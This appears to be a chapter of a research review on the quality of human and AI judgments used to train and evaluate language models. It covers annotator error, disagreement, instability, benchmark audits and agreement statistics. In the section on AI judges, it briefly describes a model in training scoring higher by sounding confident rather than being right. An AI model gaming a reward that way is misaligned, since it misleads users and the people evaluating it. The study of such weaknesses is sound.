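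Experts who can't judge a whole answer may still be able to rule out some possibilities. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes using such judgments for problems that cross several specialties. For example, a cardiologist may not know what is causing a patient's symptoms but may be certain that it isn't the heart. If four causes are equally likely, reliably excluding one provides 0.42 bits of information, about a fifth of the 2 bits from the correct diagnosis. Developers would need many such judgments, but each would be within the expert's competence.

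### AI that helps human judges

A developer can have a model do part of the checking instead of giving annotators more time. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*, using 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. Crowd workers and an AI fact-checker, both with access to web search, judged whether each sentence was accurate. The researchers compared these verdicts with labels from more reliable human raters.

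| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One crowd worker, on average | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of crowd workers | 80.6% |
| AI fact-checker | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowd workers judging the sentences it was unsure about | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowd workers seeing the evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

The researchers measured the AI's confidence by running it 50 times on each sentence and counting how often it gave the same verdict. They passed a sentence to the crowd workers if at most 62% of the runs agreed. The crowd workers' majority verdict was right on 71% of these 280 sentences, compared with 61% for the AI. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain from combining the AI with crowd workers might be smaller on new ones.

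Crowd workers relied too much on the AI when they saw its verdict, reasoning and confidence. They did best when they saw only search results and quotations and had to decide for themselves. This kind of help appears to have raised their accuracy on the 280 difficult sentences to about 85%. But as the workers gained practice, the search results and quotations stopped helping, and the more leading kinds of help made their answers worse. A team that tests an assistant only once, on beginners, could easily keep using it after it has started to make answers worse.

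People often fail to correct an AI even when they doubt it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos and then saw an AI's ratings, some of which the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts spotted 29% of the errors of two points and 55% of the errors of four points. They changed their ratings about as often after seeing a wrong AI rating (21%) as after seeing a correct one (17%). Recording only the final ratings would hide many of these doubts.

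In a different arrangement, the model writes and the human criticizes. Cen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight*, needed video descriptions of 200 to 400 words that covered details such as camera movement. Trained annotators first labeled the details that are easy to miss, and a model turned the labels into a draft. The annotators then wrote what was wrong or missing, the model revised the draft, and the annotators corrected their criticism if the revision still had errors.

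Cen and colleagues report that this method was faster and more accurate than having people edit the text themselves. It suits the task because models write fluently but confuse left with right or describe movements that aren't in the video. Each item also ends up with a worse version, a better version and a written explanation of the difference, which can be used to train a model on preferences or on writing critiques. Annotators still need skill, since untrained people often mistake a camera moving forward for a zoom.

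### Secret chatbots and subcontractors

In these experiments, the researchers knew which judgments came from a machine, but contractors can hand their work to a chatbot without telling anyone. Donhauser and colleagues told their crowd workers and students not to use outside help, but could not rule out that some used a language model anyway.

Software that detects AI-written text offers little protection against annotators who submit a chatbot's work as their own. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) tested detectors on summaries of academic papers. After another program had reworded AI-written summaries to sound more human, the detectors caught fewer than 4% of them. One detector also flagged between 64% and 80% of the human-written summaries that an AI had only polished, and another flagged between 38% and 49%. An annotation company that used such software could punish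 people who had asked a chatbot to correct their English, while missing those who had it write the whole response. Detectors also can't check a label that consists only of a choice between A and B, because there is no text to examine.

Checking how well annotators agree could make the problem worse, as it can with suggested labels. If three contractors secretly used the same chatbot, they would look unusually reliable, but the buyer would get little more information than from a single run of the chatbot.

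Subcontracting can remove both competence and care from annotation. *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (November 2026), an article in the Chinese business publication Z Finance, relays another outlet's account of an order for 100,000 questions and answers on law, medicine and programming. An AI developer in Beijing reportedly paid 50 yuan per item. The main contractor passed the work on for 30 yuan, a second company passed it on for 12 to 15, and the students who finally did it received 1.5 to 3 yuan, less than half a US dollar.

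According to Z Finance, buyers usually inspect only 3% to 5% of the items, so contractors took great care over the first 5% and had a script generate the rest. This journalistic account covers one order, does not name the companies, and does not measure how common the practice is. If the account is accurate, the trick depended on the buyer checking the first items delivered. A random sample of even 100 items would almost certainly have included dozens of fakes, though the buyer would still have needed someone able to recognize them.

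### Whether AI can replace human judges

If contractors can pass off a chatbot's labels as their own, a developer might save money by using the chatbot openly. Three crowd workers cost about £0.41 per sentence for the restaurant reviews. Donhauser and colleagues estimated that running a model on one's own hardware would cost at most a quarter of a US cent.

The main argument against using AI judges is that they inherit human errors, because they learn what a good answer looks like from human writing and labels. If people trust confident prose too readily, as the crowd workers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment did, the AI judge will learn to overrate it too, and the model in training can then score higher by sounding confident.

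There is some evidence of such errors in recent models. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models on pairs of plans for machine learning experiments. The plans in each pair were the same except for one flaw that the researchers had added. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended on which plan came first. They also favored plans that were specific and followed common practice, even when those features contained the flaw. People have similar weaknesses, though this doesn't prove that the models learned them from people.

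Defenders of AI judges can reply that people make these mistakes too, often more of them. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the AI fact-checker was right far more often than a typical crowd worker. For *TimeSage-EV* (2026), a person and an AI judge graded 300 answers to questions about changing data. They agreed 94.5% of the time on whether an answer covered the required points and 98.4% on whether its claims were faithful to the reference answer, but 76% on the broader question of quality.

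An early comparison made AI judges look worse than they were. Yan and colleagues wrote that people hired from the public matched Baichuan's trained annotators about 70% of the time, while GPT-4 matched them only 64% of the time. But the 64% figure came from 85 pairs that Baichuan had picked mainly because the two human groups disagreed about them. On these pairs, GPT-4 matched the public only 44% of the time.

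A model can inherit errors from the people it learned from and still do better than they do. Training on many people's labels can average out their individual errors, and looking things up can correct some of the errors they share.

Using several different models helps if they make different mistakes. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had leading models and two commercial review tools look for them. The best system found 71 and the worst found 30, but together they found 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all deletions of information rather than inserted mistakes. The experiment did not count false alarms, which also add up when results are pooled.

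Most of these results still use human judgment as the standard of comparison. Without labels from more careful people for the same sentences, we would not know that the AI fact-checker beat typical crowd workers. Human experts can also improve an AI judge. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes AI judges built to apply experts' standards for neutrality and source quality. The judges' F1 scores against the experts' consensus ranged from 0.81 to 0.97, and on source quality they did much better than leading models without this preparation.

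The argument about inherited errors is strongest where an AI judge can rely only on human opinion. For the question about lithium and ibuprofen, a model can consult a list of drug interactions and may well be more reliable than most annotators. It can also check whether the studies cited in an answer about rent control exist. But it can only predict how tenants and landlords would weigh their conflicting interests, and developers would have to ask real tenants and landlords to check the prediction. And if the annotators' authority comes from representing the public, even a perfect prediction would not give the model that authority.

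## Label error, ambiguity and legitimate disagreement

Equally knowledgeable and careful annotators can still label the same item differently. In one example from *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace is the better gift. One chatbot answer discusses style and other factors in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that the choice depends on personal preference.

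Suppose two of four annotators prefer the long answer and two prefer the short one. The split could have any of four sources:

| Source | In this example | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistake | An annotator clicked on the wrong answer | Ask the annotator to review the label | Correct the label |
| Missing information | One annotator imagines a user browsing at home, another a user standing in a shop | Add the missing detail and see whether the votes converge | Rewrite the item |
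| Stable difference between people | One annotator likes thorough answers, another likes short ones | Group the labels by person and look for the same taste on other items | Keep both answers, if the target is what people prefer |
| One person's instability | An annotator has no settled preference and picks whichever answer appeals that day | Show the same person the same item again later | Record a weak preference or a tie |

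The team might begin by showing every annotator the pair of answers again two weeks later. If an annotator switches from the long answer to the short one, the team can ask why. A reply like "I mixed up the two boxes" suggests a mistake, while "I could go either way" suggests an unstable preference. Next, the team adds to the question that the user is in a shop that closes in five minutes. If another annotator then switches to the short answer, the original question lacked context they needed. An annotator who still prefers the long answer, and who chose the longer answer in most other comparisons, probably has a stable taste for detail.

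No single test is enough to tell label errors from legitimate disagreement. An annotator who has misunderstood an instruction will repeat the same mistake on every item, which looks like a consistent preference until somebody reviews the labels. Several annotators can share a misunderstanding, as the linguistics students who labeled TED talks may have done, so grouping labels by person can make an error look like a point of view. *NUTMEG* (2025) presents a statistical model that estimates how competent each annotator is and where whole groups consistently differ. This helps separate careless individuals from groups with their own view, but labels alone can't show whether a group's view is a misunderstanding.

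### Mistakes that annotators withdraw

In *The 'Problem' of Human Label Variation* (2022), the computer scientist Barbara Plank introduced the term "human label variation" for differences between labels that are all plausible. She avoided the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views can't all be right. Her term covers ambiguous items, uncertain annotators, real differences of opinion and questions with several correct answers. It excludes mistakes, so a team that wants to preserve variation needs a way to find the mistakes first.

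Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, tried to separate label errors from legitimate disagreement by having annotators review their own labels. Four annotators read 500 pairs of sentences on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and labeled whether the first sentence makes the second true, makes it false, or does neither. They could give a pair more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they saw everyone's labels and reasons, including their own, without names, and marked whether each reason made sense. The researchers counted a label as an error if none of the annotators who gave it still accepted their own reason.

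In one item, the first sentence said that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents each, and the second said that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator had labeled the second sentence false because the text says "5 or 6 cents, not $5". On review, this annotator rejected their own reason, presumably because the lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one, but two of the other three annotators accepted it.

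The annotators rejected about 11% of their own reasons, and 188 of the 500 items (37.6%) had at least one error. Before the review, an item had 1.76 different labels on average. Removing the errors reduced this to 1.50, and keeping only the labels that most of the other annotators accepted reduced it to 1.28. Perfect agreement would give an average of 1, so self-correction removed about a third of the variation and review by others about three fifths.

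These figures show that mistakes can account for much of the variation on a task while much still remains. They don't give a general error rate, because people had already disagreed on these items. It is also unclear how many of the withdrawn labels were strictly mistakes. A colleague's reason may have persuaded an annotator to drop a defensible reading, or the annotator may have felt differently a month later. Having annotators relabel the items from scratch before reading anyone's reasons would have helped separate these possibilities.

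### Errors in tests that experts checked

The labels that developers use to test models also contain errors. Weber-Genzel and colleagues cite earlier audits that found errors in standard test sets, including Northcutt and colleagues' 2021 audit of ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. Recent audits have found serious problems even in tests that specialists had reviewed item by item.

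SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real bugs. Each task contains a bug report from a public software project and the code as it was before programmers fixed the bug. The model writes a fix without seeing the tests used to grade it, and the fix passes only if every test succeeds. These tests serve as the label because they determine which fixes count as correct. In 2024, OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three people independently checking each one, and kept 500 for a cleaner version called SWE-bench Verified.

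OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at this cleaner version. The company audited the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. They found material problems in 59.4% of the 138 tasks:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details that a correct fix didn't need. One set of tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the bug report never mentioned.
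- In 18.8%, the tests also checked for things the task hadn't asked for. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The remaining 5.1% had various other problems.

OpenAI audited tasks that a strong model had trouble with, and unfair tests are one cause of such trouble, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. It represents 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500. The 362 unaudited tasks could have the opposite problem, with tests so lenient that wrong fixes pass, which an audit of failures would miss. If nobody could fairly solve the 82 tasks, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, so there was little room left to measure progress.

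Many of these problems stem from missing information as much as from mistakes. Adding the name `get_annotation` to the bug report would make that task fair without changing its tests. Until such gaps are fixed, the tests reward models for producing details they weren't given. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and the company found evidence that some of the solutions were in the model's training data.

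OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited that too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher who read their reports judged 200 broken. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task, and this review found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

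This estimate could be too low, because nobody reviewed the 445 tasks that had passed the filter. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. One likely reason is that some tests check too little. The engineers chose this as the main problem for 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI agents chose it for 4.1%.

Three experts reviewed each task in SWE-bench Verified but missed the problems. Such flaws are hard to notice while models fail most tasks, because an unfair failure looks like any other, but they stand out once a model solves nearly everything else. AI has also made these flaws easier to find. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' 2024 study, GPT-4 was the best automatic method for finding errors but still did worse than people. OpenAI's newer agents could run the tests and inspect the code.

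### When the item leaves something out

Annotators who disagree can all be right if the item allows them to answer different questions. *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023) examined the reasons annotators gave for their labels on a task like Weber-Genzel and colleagues'. Labels often differed because annotators judged the truth of different parts of the sentence. In about 13% of cases, annotators gave the same label despite understanding the text differently. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that annotators who gave the same type of reason usually chose the same label. This would make sense if much of the variation arises when people interpret an item, before they choose a label.

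The same happens with requests to chatbots. In an item from Zhang and colleagues' study, a user writes "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). In one answer, the chatbot describes itself as a robust and scalable server. In the other, it agrees to pretend and shows the kind of command line a real server would show. An annotator who thinks the user wants a role-playing game might prefer the first, while one who thinks the user wants to practice database commands would prefer the second. Another sentence from the user would probably make clear which they wanted.

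Adding context to a vague request is a revealing test, but it can also turn the request into a different one. If real users often send requests that vague, a developer may need to know how people react to the original version. The best response might then be to ask what the user meant.

### Diverging Preferences

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets used to train reward models. For MultiPref, four annotators compared the two chatbot answers in each of about 10,000 pairs. For HelpSteer2, three to five annotators rated the helpfulness of each answer in about 12,000 pairs on a scale of 1 to 5. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the items with the most disagreement, so the researchers obtained the individual ratings for the full dataset.

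"Diverging Preferences: When do Annotators Disagree and do Models Know?" classifies a pair of answers as diverging if annotators disagreed about which was better, unless all their preferences were slight. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Some annotators strongly preferred one answer while others strongly preferred the other in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

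Like the agreement rate Phan cites, these shares don't measure how much of the disagreement was legitimate. If every pair had one correct answer and each of four annotators independently picked it 88% of the time, they would disagree on about 40% of the pairs through mistakes alone, leaving aside ties and slight preferences.

To find out why annotators disagreed, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and drew up ten categories of causes. Three of the researchers then classified 50 more pairs from each dataset. A pair could have several causes, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

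| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical difficulty of the answer | 10% | 10% |
| Request open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |
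| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both answers refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the answers | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from individual taste rather than annotators' errors. Their categories make this plausible but don't establish it, because the researchers inferred the causes from the text of the answers and did not ask the annotators. Nearly any two chatbot answers differ in length, so a difference in length doesn't show that people disagreed because of it. A fairer test would have been to also classify pairs on which annotators agreed and check whether length differences were less common there. The three researchers also agreed only moderately on the causes, with coefficients of about 0.6.

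The last row of the table counts pairs in which a chatbot's answer contained a false statement or another fault. It does not measure annotators' mistakes, because annotators may have missed the fault or weighed it differently. Missing a false statement is a mistake, but thinking it unimportant may be a matter of opinion. No annotator judged the same pair twice, so some apparent differences in taste could be inconsistency in an annotator's own judgments.

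The study provides stronger evidence about how reward models handle these pairs. The researchers trained reward models on each dataset and tested them on 500 new pairs. One model, trained on HelpSteer2 to predict helpfulness ratings, gave the two answers scores that differed by an average of 1.57 points when annotators had agreed on the better answer, 1.22 when they had diverged, and 0.86 when most had called the pair a tie. So the model scored the answers closer together when annotators were divided than when they agreed, but it still scored one clearly higher.

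A second test examined whether a small gap between two answers' scores indicates that people disagreed about them. Each comparison included one pair of answers with strong disagreement and one without, so guessing would identify the divided pair half the time. Reward models that gave each answer a single score identified it only 40% to 49% of the time. Training on every annotator's label, instead of one combined label per pair, did not fix this. A Bradley-Terry model can learn how people are divided if many items are alike, but roughly 10,000 varied pairs were not enough here. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained to predict the spread of ratings did somewhat better, at 58% to 65%.

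Language models acting as judges were similarly decisive. One picked a winner in 73.8% of the diverging pairs in MultiPref, about as often as in the pairs on which people agreed (73.1%). In a separate benchmark, the researchers found six ambiguous requests in which a model had asked the user for clarification. The judge preferred another model's direct answer in five of them. A developer who relies on such a judge would discourage models from asking for information they need.

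### The same person on another day

Opinion researchers have known for decades that people answer questions on which they have no settled view. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. Annotation teams seldom check for this inconsistency. *Consistency is Key* (2023) reviewed research on language data and found that authors often report how well annotators agree with one another but rarely how consistently each annotator labels the same item.

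*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few direct tests of whether people give the same answer when they repeat a preference comparison. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Only one answer in each pair used personal information about them. Ten participants returned after three days and judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called that answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better.

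The people judging these answers had asked the questions themselves, so they had as much context as anyone could have, but they still often changed their minds. If each participant had a fixed preference for every pair and each response independently matched it 80% of the time, two responses would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). However, ten people are too few for a precise estimate, and calling the answers equal on a return visit counted as a change.

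People are far more consistent on some other tasks. In *Correction as Annotation* (2026), an expert marked the grammar of medieval Latin documents. When the same phrases came up again weeks or months later, the expert's decisions matched the earlier ones at least 99% of the time. The documents were formulaic and grammar has rules, so this is close to the best consistency one can expect. A person can also be consistent on one part of a task but not on another. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, had an expert divide three Sumerian myths into segments and label what each segment did in the story. Months later, the expert divided the myths in much the same places but labeled the segments differently.

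If annotators rate consistently over time but disagree with each other, that would suggest lasting differences between them. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) provides a partial example. Annotators rated how similar two chatbot responses were on a five-point scale, and later rated some pairs again in reverse order. None of the repeated ratings changed by more than one point, but the agreement coefficient between annotators was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Each annotator may have consistently applied a different idea of what "similar in meaning" requires. This evidence is suggestive at best, because one point is a generous tolerance on a five-point scale.

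### Do similar prompts call for similar scores?

Ghafouri and colleagues, who found the greeting with ratings of 10, 50 and 100, examined how consistently individual annotators scored similar prompts. They used data from PRISM, where people rated chatbot answers, and PluriHarms, where people rated how harmful it would be to fulfill a request. A computer model measured the similarity of the prompts. The researchers called a pair of similar prompts inconsistent if the same annotator's scores for them differed by at least 15 points out of 100. By this definition, the median annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of their similar pairs in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

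The PRISM figure is probably weak evidence of instability, because participants rated answers, and two answers to the same prompt can differ greatly in quality. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs with nearly identical prompts in Ghafouri and colleagues' main results, only 65 also had the same answers. In the other 71, the scores may have differed because one answer was better.

The counts behind the 56.4% are also unclear. The main results list 683 similar pairs, 20% of them inconsistent. A later check with the same similarity threshold lists 43,933 pairs, 55% of them inconsistent. The median of 56.4% fits this larger count, which is about 31 pairs per annotator. PRISM showed people up to four answers to each opening message. Four answers form six pairs, so five opening messages would produce 30 pairs. If the larger count consists mainly of such pairs, the 56.4% shows that people saw differences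 between competing answers, as the task asked them to.

Stronger evidence comes from 44 cases in which the same person's scores for an identical prompt, answer and model differed by 15 points or more. In one, a chatbot gave a noncommittal reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and the annotator scored it 87 once and 54 another time. The reply might seem balanced on one reading and evasive on another. In another case, the chatbot only repeated the user's words, and the annotator's scores were 47 and 1. The 47 looks like a mistake, which a review would probably have corrected. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 cases, such as greetings, there was nothing to have a preference about. They do not report how many identical repeats received similar scores, so the 44 cases show that instability exists but not how common it is.

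PluriHarms is a better test because annotators rated the requests themselves. The analysis covers 100 annotators but only seven pairs of requests, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged that the requests in four of those pairs differed in substance. In one pair, both requests asked how to win a child's trust online, but the first concerned children under 12 and the second concerned teenagers, so the researchers expected a higher harm rating for the first. Yet the 36.7% inconsistency rate includes every gap of 15 points or more, even those in the expected direction. By the researchers' own classification, the annotator had correctly given the more harmful request a clearly higher score in about 106 of the 240 pairs of ratings counted as inconsistent.

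In the three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, scores differed by more than 15 points 29% of the time and by more than 30 points 17% of the time. One annotator scored a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. The equivalence of even these pairs is debatable. In a pair about finding weaknesses in an app, only one request added "without exploiting them", and the researchers had treated a statement of safe intentions in a different pair as a reason for a lower harm rating.

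Ghafouri and colleagues also found that consistent annotators rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, and that removing inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. For this analysis, they measured consistency by comparing how much a person's scores varied within a theme, such as privacy, with how much that person's scores varied in general. But some privacy requests are harmless and others are dangerous. An annotator who distinguished between them would look less consistent than one who scored them all 90, so a filter based on this measure could remove some of the most discerning annotators.

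### Noise, signal and the missing data

Disagreement between annotators can contain both errors and legitimate differences in judgment. Many pipelines treat it as noise, keeping the majority answer and discarding the rest, while researchers who want to preserve minority views treat it as signal. In Weber-Genzel and colleagues' study, annotators withdrew many of their own labels, and training on those labels would have taught a model mistakes. But the items still had an average of 1.5 different labels afterwards, and a majority vote would have removed that remaining variation.

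Instability fits neither slogan well. A person who changes their answer after three days hasn't necessarily made a mistake, but they aren't expressing a lasting view either. People in the memory study reversed slight preferences more often than strong ones, so frequent reversals may show that two answers are about equally good. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses an answer 75% of the time has a weak preference worth recording. In the case of the greeting, however, the variation reveals nothing about what the annotator values.

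Even an annotator's stable personal taste counts as signal only when the labels are meant to record what people think, not when they are meant to record whether an output follows a company's policy.

In principle, a team can calculate how much disagreement is due to instability. Suppose person i chooses answer A with probability p_i, and the average probability across people is p̄. Then, for a choice between two answers:

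2p̄(1 − p̄) = average of 2p_i(1 − p_i) + 2 × variance of p_i

The left side is how often two randomly chosen people disagree. The first term on the right is how often one person disagrees with their own earlier answer, and the second is the disagreement due to lasting differences between people. As an illustration, if we combined the memory study's 68% self-agreement with the 63% agreement between experts that Phan cites, one person would disagree with themselves 32% of the time and two people would disagree with each other 37% of the time. Individual instability would account for 32/37, or 86%, of the disagreement, and lasting differences for the other 14%.

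The two figures come from different people judging different things, so this is not an estimate for any real dataset. It does show why the share of divided items can't identify the cause of disagreement. The 39% of MultiPref pairs that diverge could reflect mostly stable taste or mostly instability, and only repeated judgments would show which. Even the lasting differences could include a misread instruction or an annotator's habitual assumption about information missing from the item, so the team would still need to review labels and add context.

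None of these studies applied all four tests to the same items. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had annotators review their labels but not repeat the task. Zhang and colleagues had several people label each item, but nobody labeled the same item twice. The memory study did collect repeated labels, but only one person could judge each item.

Repeat labels are the cheapest missing data to collect. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that teams show annotators 5% to 8% of their items twice, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, and repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator. If an annotator's true rate of self-agreement is 68%, an estimate from 20 repeats would typically be off by about 10 percentage points, which is too imprecise for ranking annotators.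 The average across all 500 repeats in the example would typically be within about 2 points of the true rate for the whole project.

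## Measuring agreement and quality

Having an annotator label the same item more than once shows how consistent that annotator is. Most projects instead measure how often different annotators give the same answer. This needs no answer key, but the same labels can look good or bad depending on the formula used to calculate agreement.

### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two annotators gave the same label. Some of it is luck, since two people who tossed coins to choose between answers A and B would agree half the time. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

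kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement. The chance agreement, p_e, is how often the annotators would agree if each chose A at their actual rate but on random items. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for agreement below that.

Suppose Ana and Ben each compare the same 100 pairs of chatbot answers. The columns show three possible outcomes.

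| | A and B equally common | A common | A very common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both chose A | 32 | 52 | 62 |
| Only Ana chose A | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Only Ben chose A | 19 | 19 | 19 |
| Both chose B | 31 | 11 | 1 |
| Percent agreement | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 58.4% | 68.6% |
| Kappa | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.18 |

In the first column, Ana chose A 50 times and Ben chose it 51 times. By chance, they would both choose A on 0.50 × 0.51 = 25.5% of pairs and both choose B on 0.50 × 0.49 = 24.5%, for a total of 50%. Kappa is therefore (0.63 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.26. In the second column, they chose A 70 and 71 times, so chance would produce 58.4% agreement, and the same 63% is only 4.6 percentage points higher.

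Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement:

alpha = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is how often two labels drawn at random from the whole pool would differ. In the first column, D_o is 0.37. The pool has 101 As and 99 Bs, so D_e is 0.502 and alpha is 0.26, the same as kappa. Alpha is more useful when the data are less tidy. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) explains that it allows for missing labels and any number of annotators. Alpha can also treat ratings of 4 and 5 as closer than ratings of 1 and 5.

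Krippendorff regarded data with an alpha of at least 0.8 as reliable, and data with an alpha between 0.667 and 0.8 as good enough only for tentative conclusions. Other researchers call a kappa of 0.41 "moderate". Klie and colleagues point out that all such thresholds are arbitrary. Krippendorff's thresholds are hard to meet for preference comparisons, because when A and B are equally common, an alpha of 0.8 requires 90% agreement and an alpha of 0.667 requires about 83%.

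### When one answer is rare

Kappa can be close to zero even when annotators almost never disagree. In a check of test materials for *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark about when a chatbot should use what it remembers of a user's preferences, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of items and the other accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but kappa was exactly 0. This doesn't mean they judged badly, because one rejection is too few to tell whether they would recognize the same bad pair.

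Some researchers switch to a different coefficient when kappa is low despite high agreement. For *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), three experts checked a language model's labels for records of AI systems doing research. They agreed 92.6% of the time, but kappa was only 0.067 because nearly all the labels were correct. The researchers therefore emphasized PABAK, which was 0.853. But with two possible answers, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one, so it adds no information to percent agreement.

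The choice of coefficient can make a large difference to measured agreement. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators judged whether chatbot answers were complete and said yes only 11.8% of the time. For these judgments, kappa was 0.411 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.846, although both correspond to raw agreement of about 88%.

Looking directly at the rare answer is more informative. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, compared two programs meant to stop a workplace chatbot from answering controversial questions. The programs gave the same result on 87% of 7,795 questions, with a kappa of 0.09. At least one program flagged 1,075 of the questions, but both flagged only 64 of these, or 6%, which shows that they differed greatly in which questions they treated as controversial.

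### Agreement without accuracy

Suppose every question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and two annotators make their mistakes independently. If one is right with probability a and the other with probability b, they agree with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Two annotators who are each right 75% of the time therefore agree on only 62.5% of questions. They would agree just as often if one were always right and the other were right 62.5% of the time, or if each were right only 25% of the time.

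Correcting for chance doesn't expose a shared bias, so even perfect agreement doesn't guarantee any minimum accuracy. If two annotators always choose the longer answer, their kappa is 1, even if the shorter answer is better in 40% of the pairs. Disagreement limits accuracy, because when two annotators disagree about which of two answers is better, one of them must be wrong. If they disagree on 37% of the pairs, their average accuracy can't be above 81.5%.

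A team can also raise agreement by removing disagreement from the data. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a weighted kappa, which penalizes large disagreements more heavily, of 0.489 when all three to five judgments per item are included. NVIDIA's filter, which keeps the three closest judgments per item and drops the most divided items, raised it to 0.843. Then dropping items with an average near zero raised it to 0.878.

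Removing outliers would raise agreement whether or not the outliers were mistakes. The increase alone therefore doesn't show that the filter works, though the researchers present it as a sign that it does. Suppose five people toss coins to answer a yes/no question. At least three will always give the same answer, so keeping the three closest answers would produce perfect agreement even though the answers are random. The kappa of 0.890 that Wang and colleagues published for HelpSteer3-Preference comes from data filtered in much the same way. They credit it partly to strict recruitment, but we would need the unfiltered figure to tell how much recruitment helped.

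Reviewing labels raises agreement too. For *HelpSteer2* (2024), at least two people reviewed each annotation, and kappa for helpfulness rose from 0.465 to 0.706. The reviewers probably corrected mistakes, but kappa would also have risen if they had changed labels to match a taste they shared.

### Published figures for preference data

OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an early RLHF project, reported agreement rates for both annotators and researchers. The InstructGPT team later reported agreement rates too, as did Anthropic in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). More recent figures come from *TaP* (2025), in which people checked 300 preference pairs, and *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), in which annotators chose which of two stories was more like a third.

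| Source | Whose answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two annotators | 72% |
| | Two researchers | 73% |
| | An annotator and a researcher | 77% |
| Ouyang and colleagues (InstructGPT) | Two screened annotators | 72.6% |
| | Two unscreened annotators | 77.3% |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A crowd worker and a researcher | About 63% |
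| *TaP* | Two annotators | Nearly 80% |
| *SemEval-2026 Task 4* | Two annotators | 67% (alpha 0.33) |
| *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* | Two annotators | 72.1% (kappa 0.42) |

These rates are mostly between 65% and 80% and have not clearly risen since 2020. All are below the 83% needed to meet Krippendorff's lower threshold when two options are chosen equally often.

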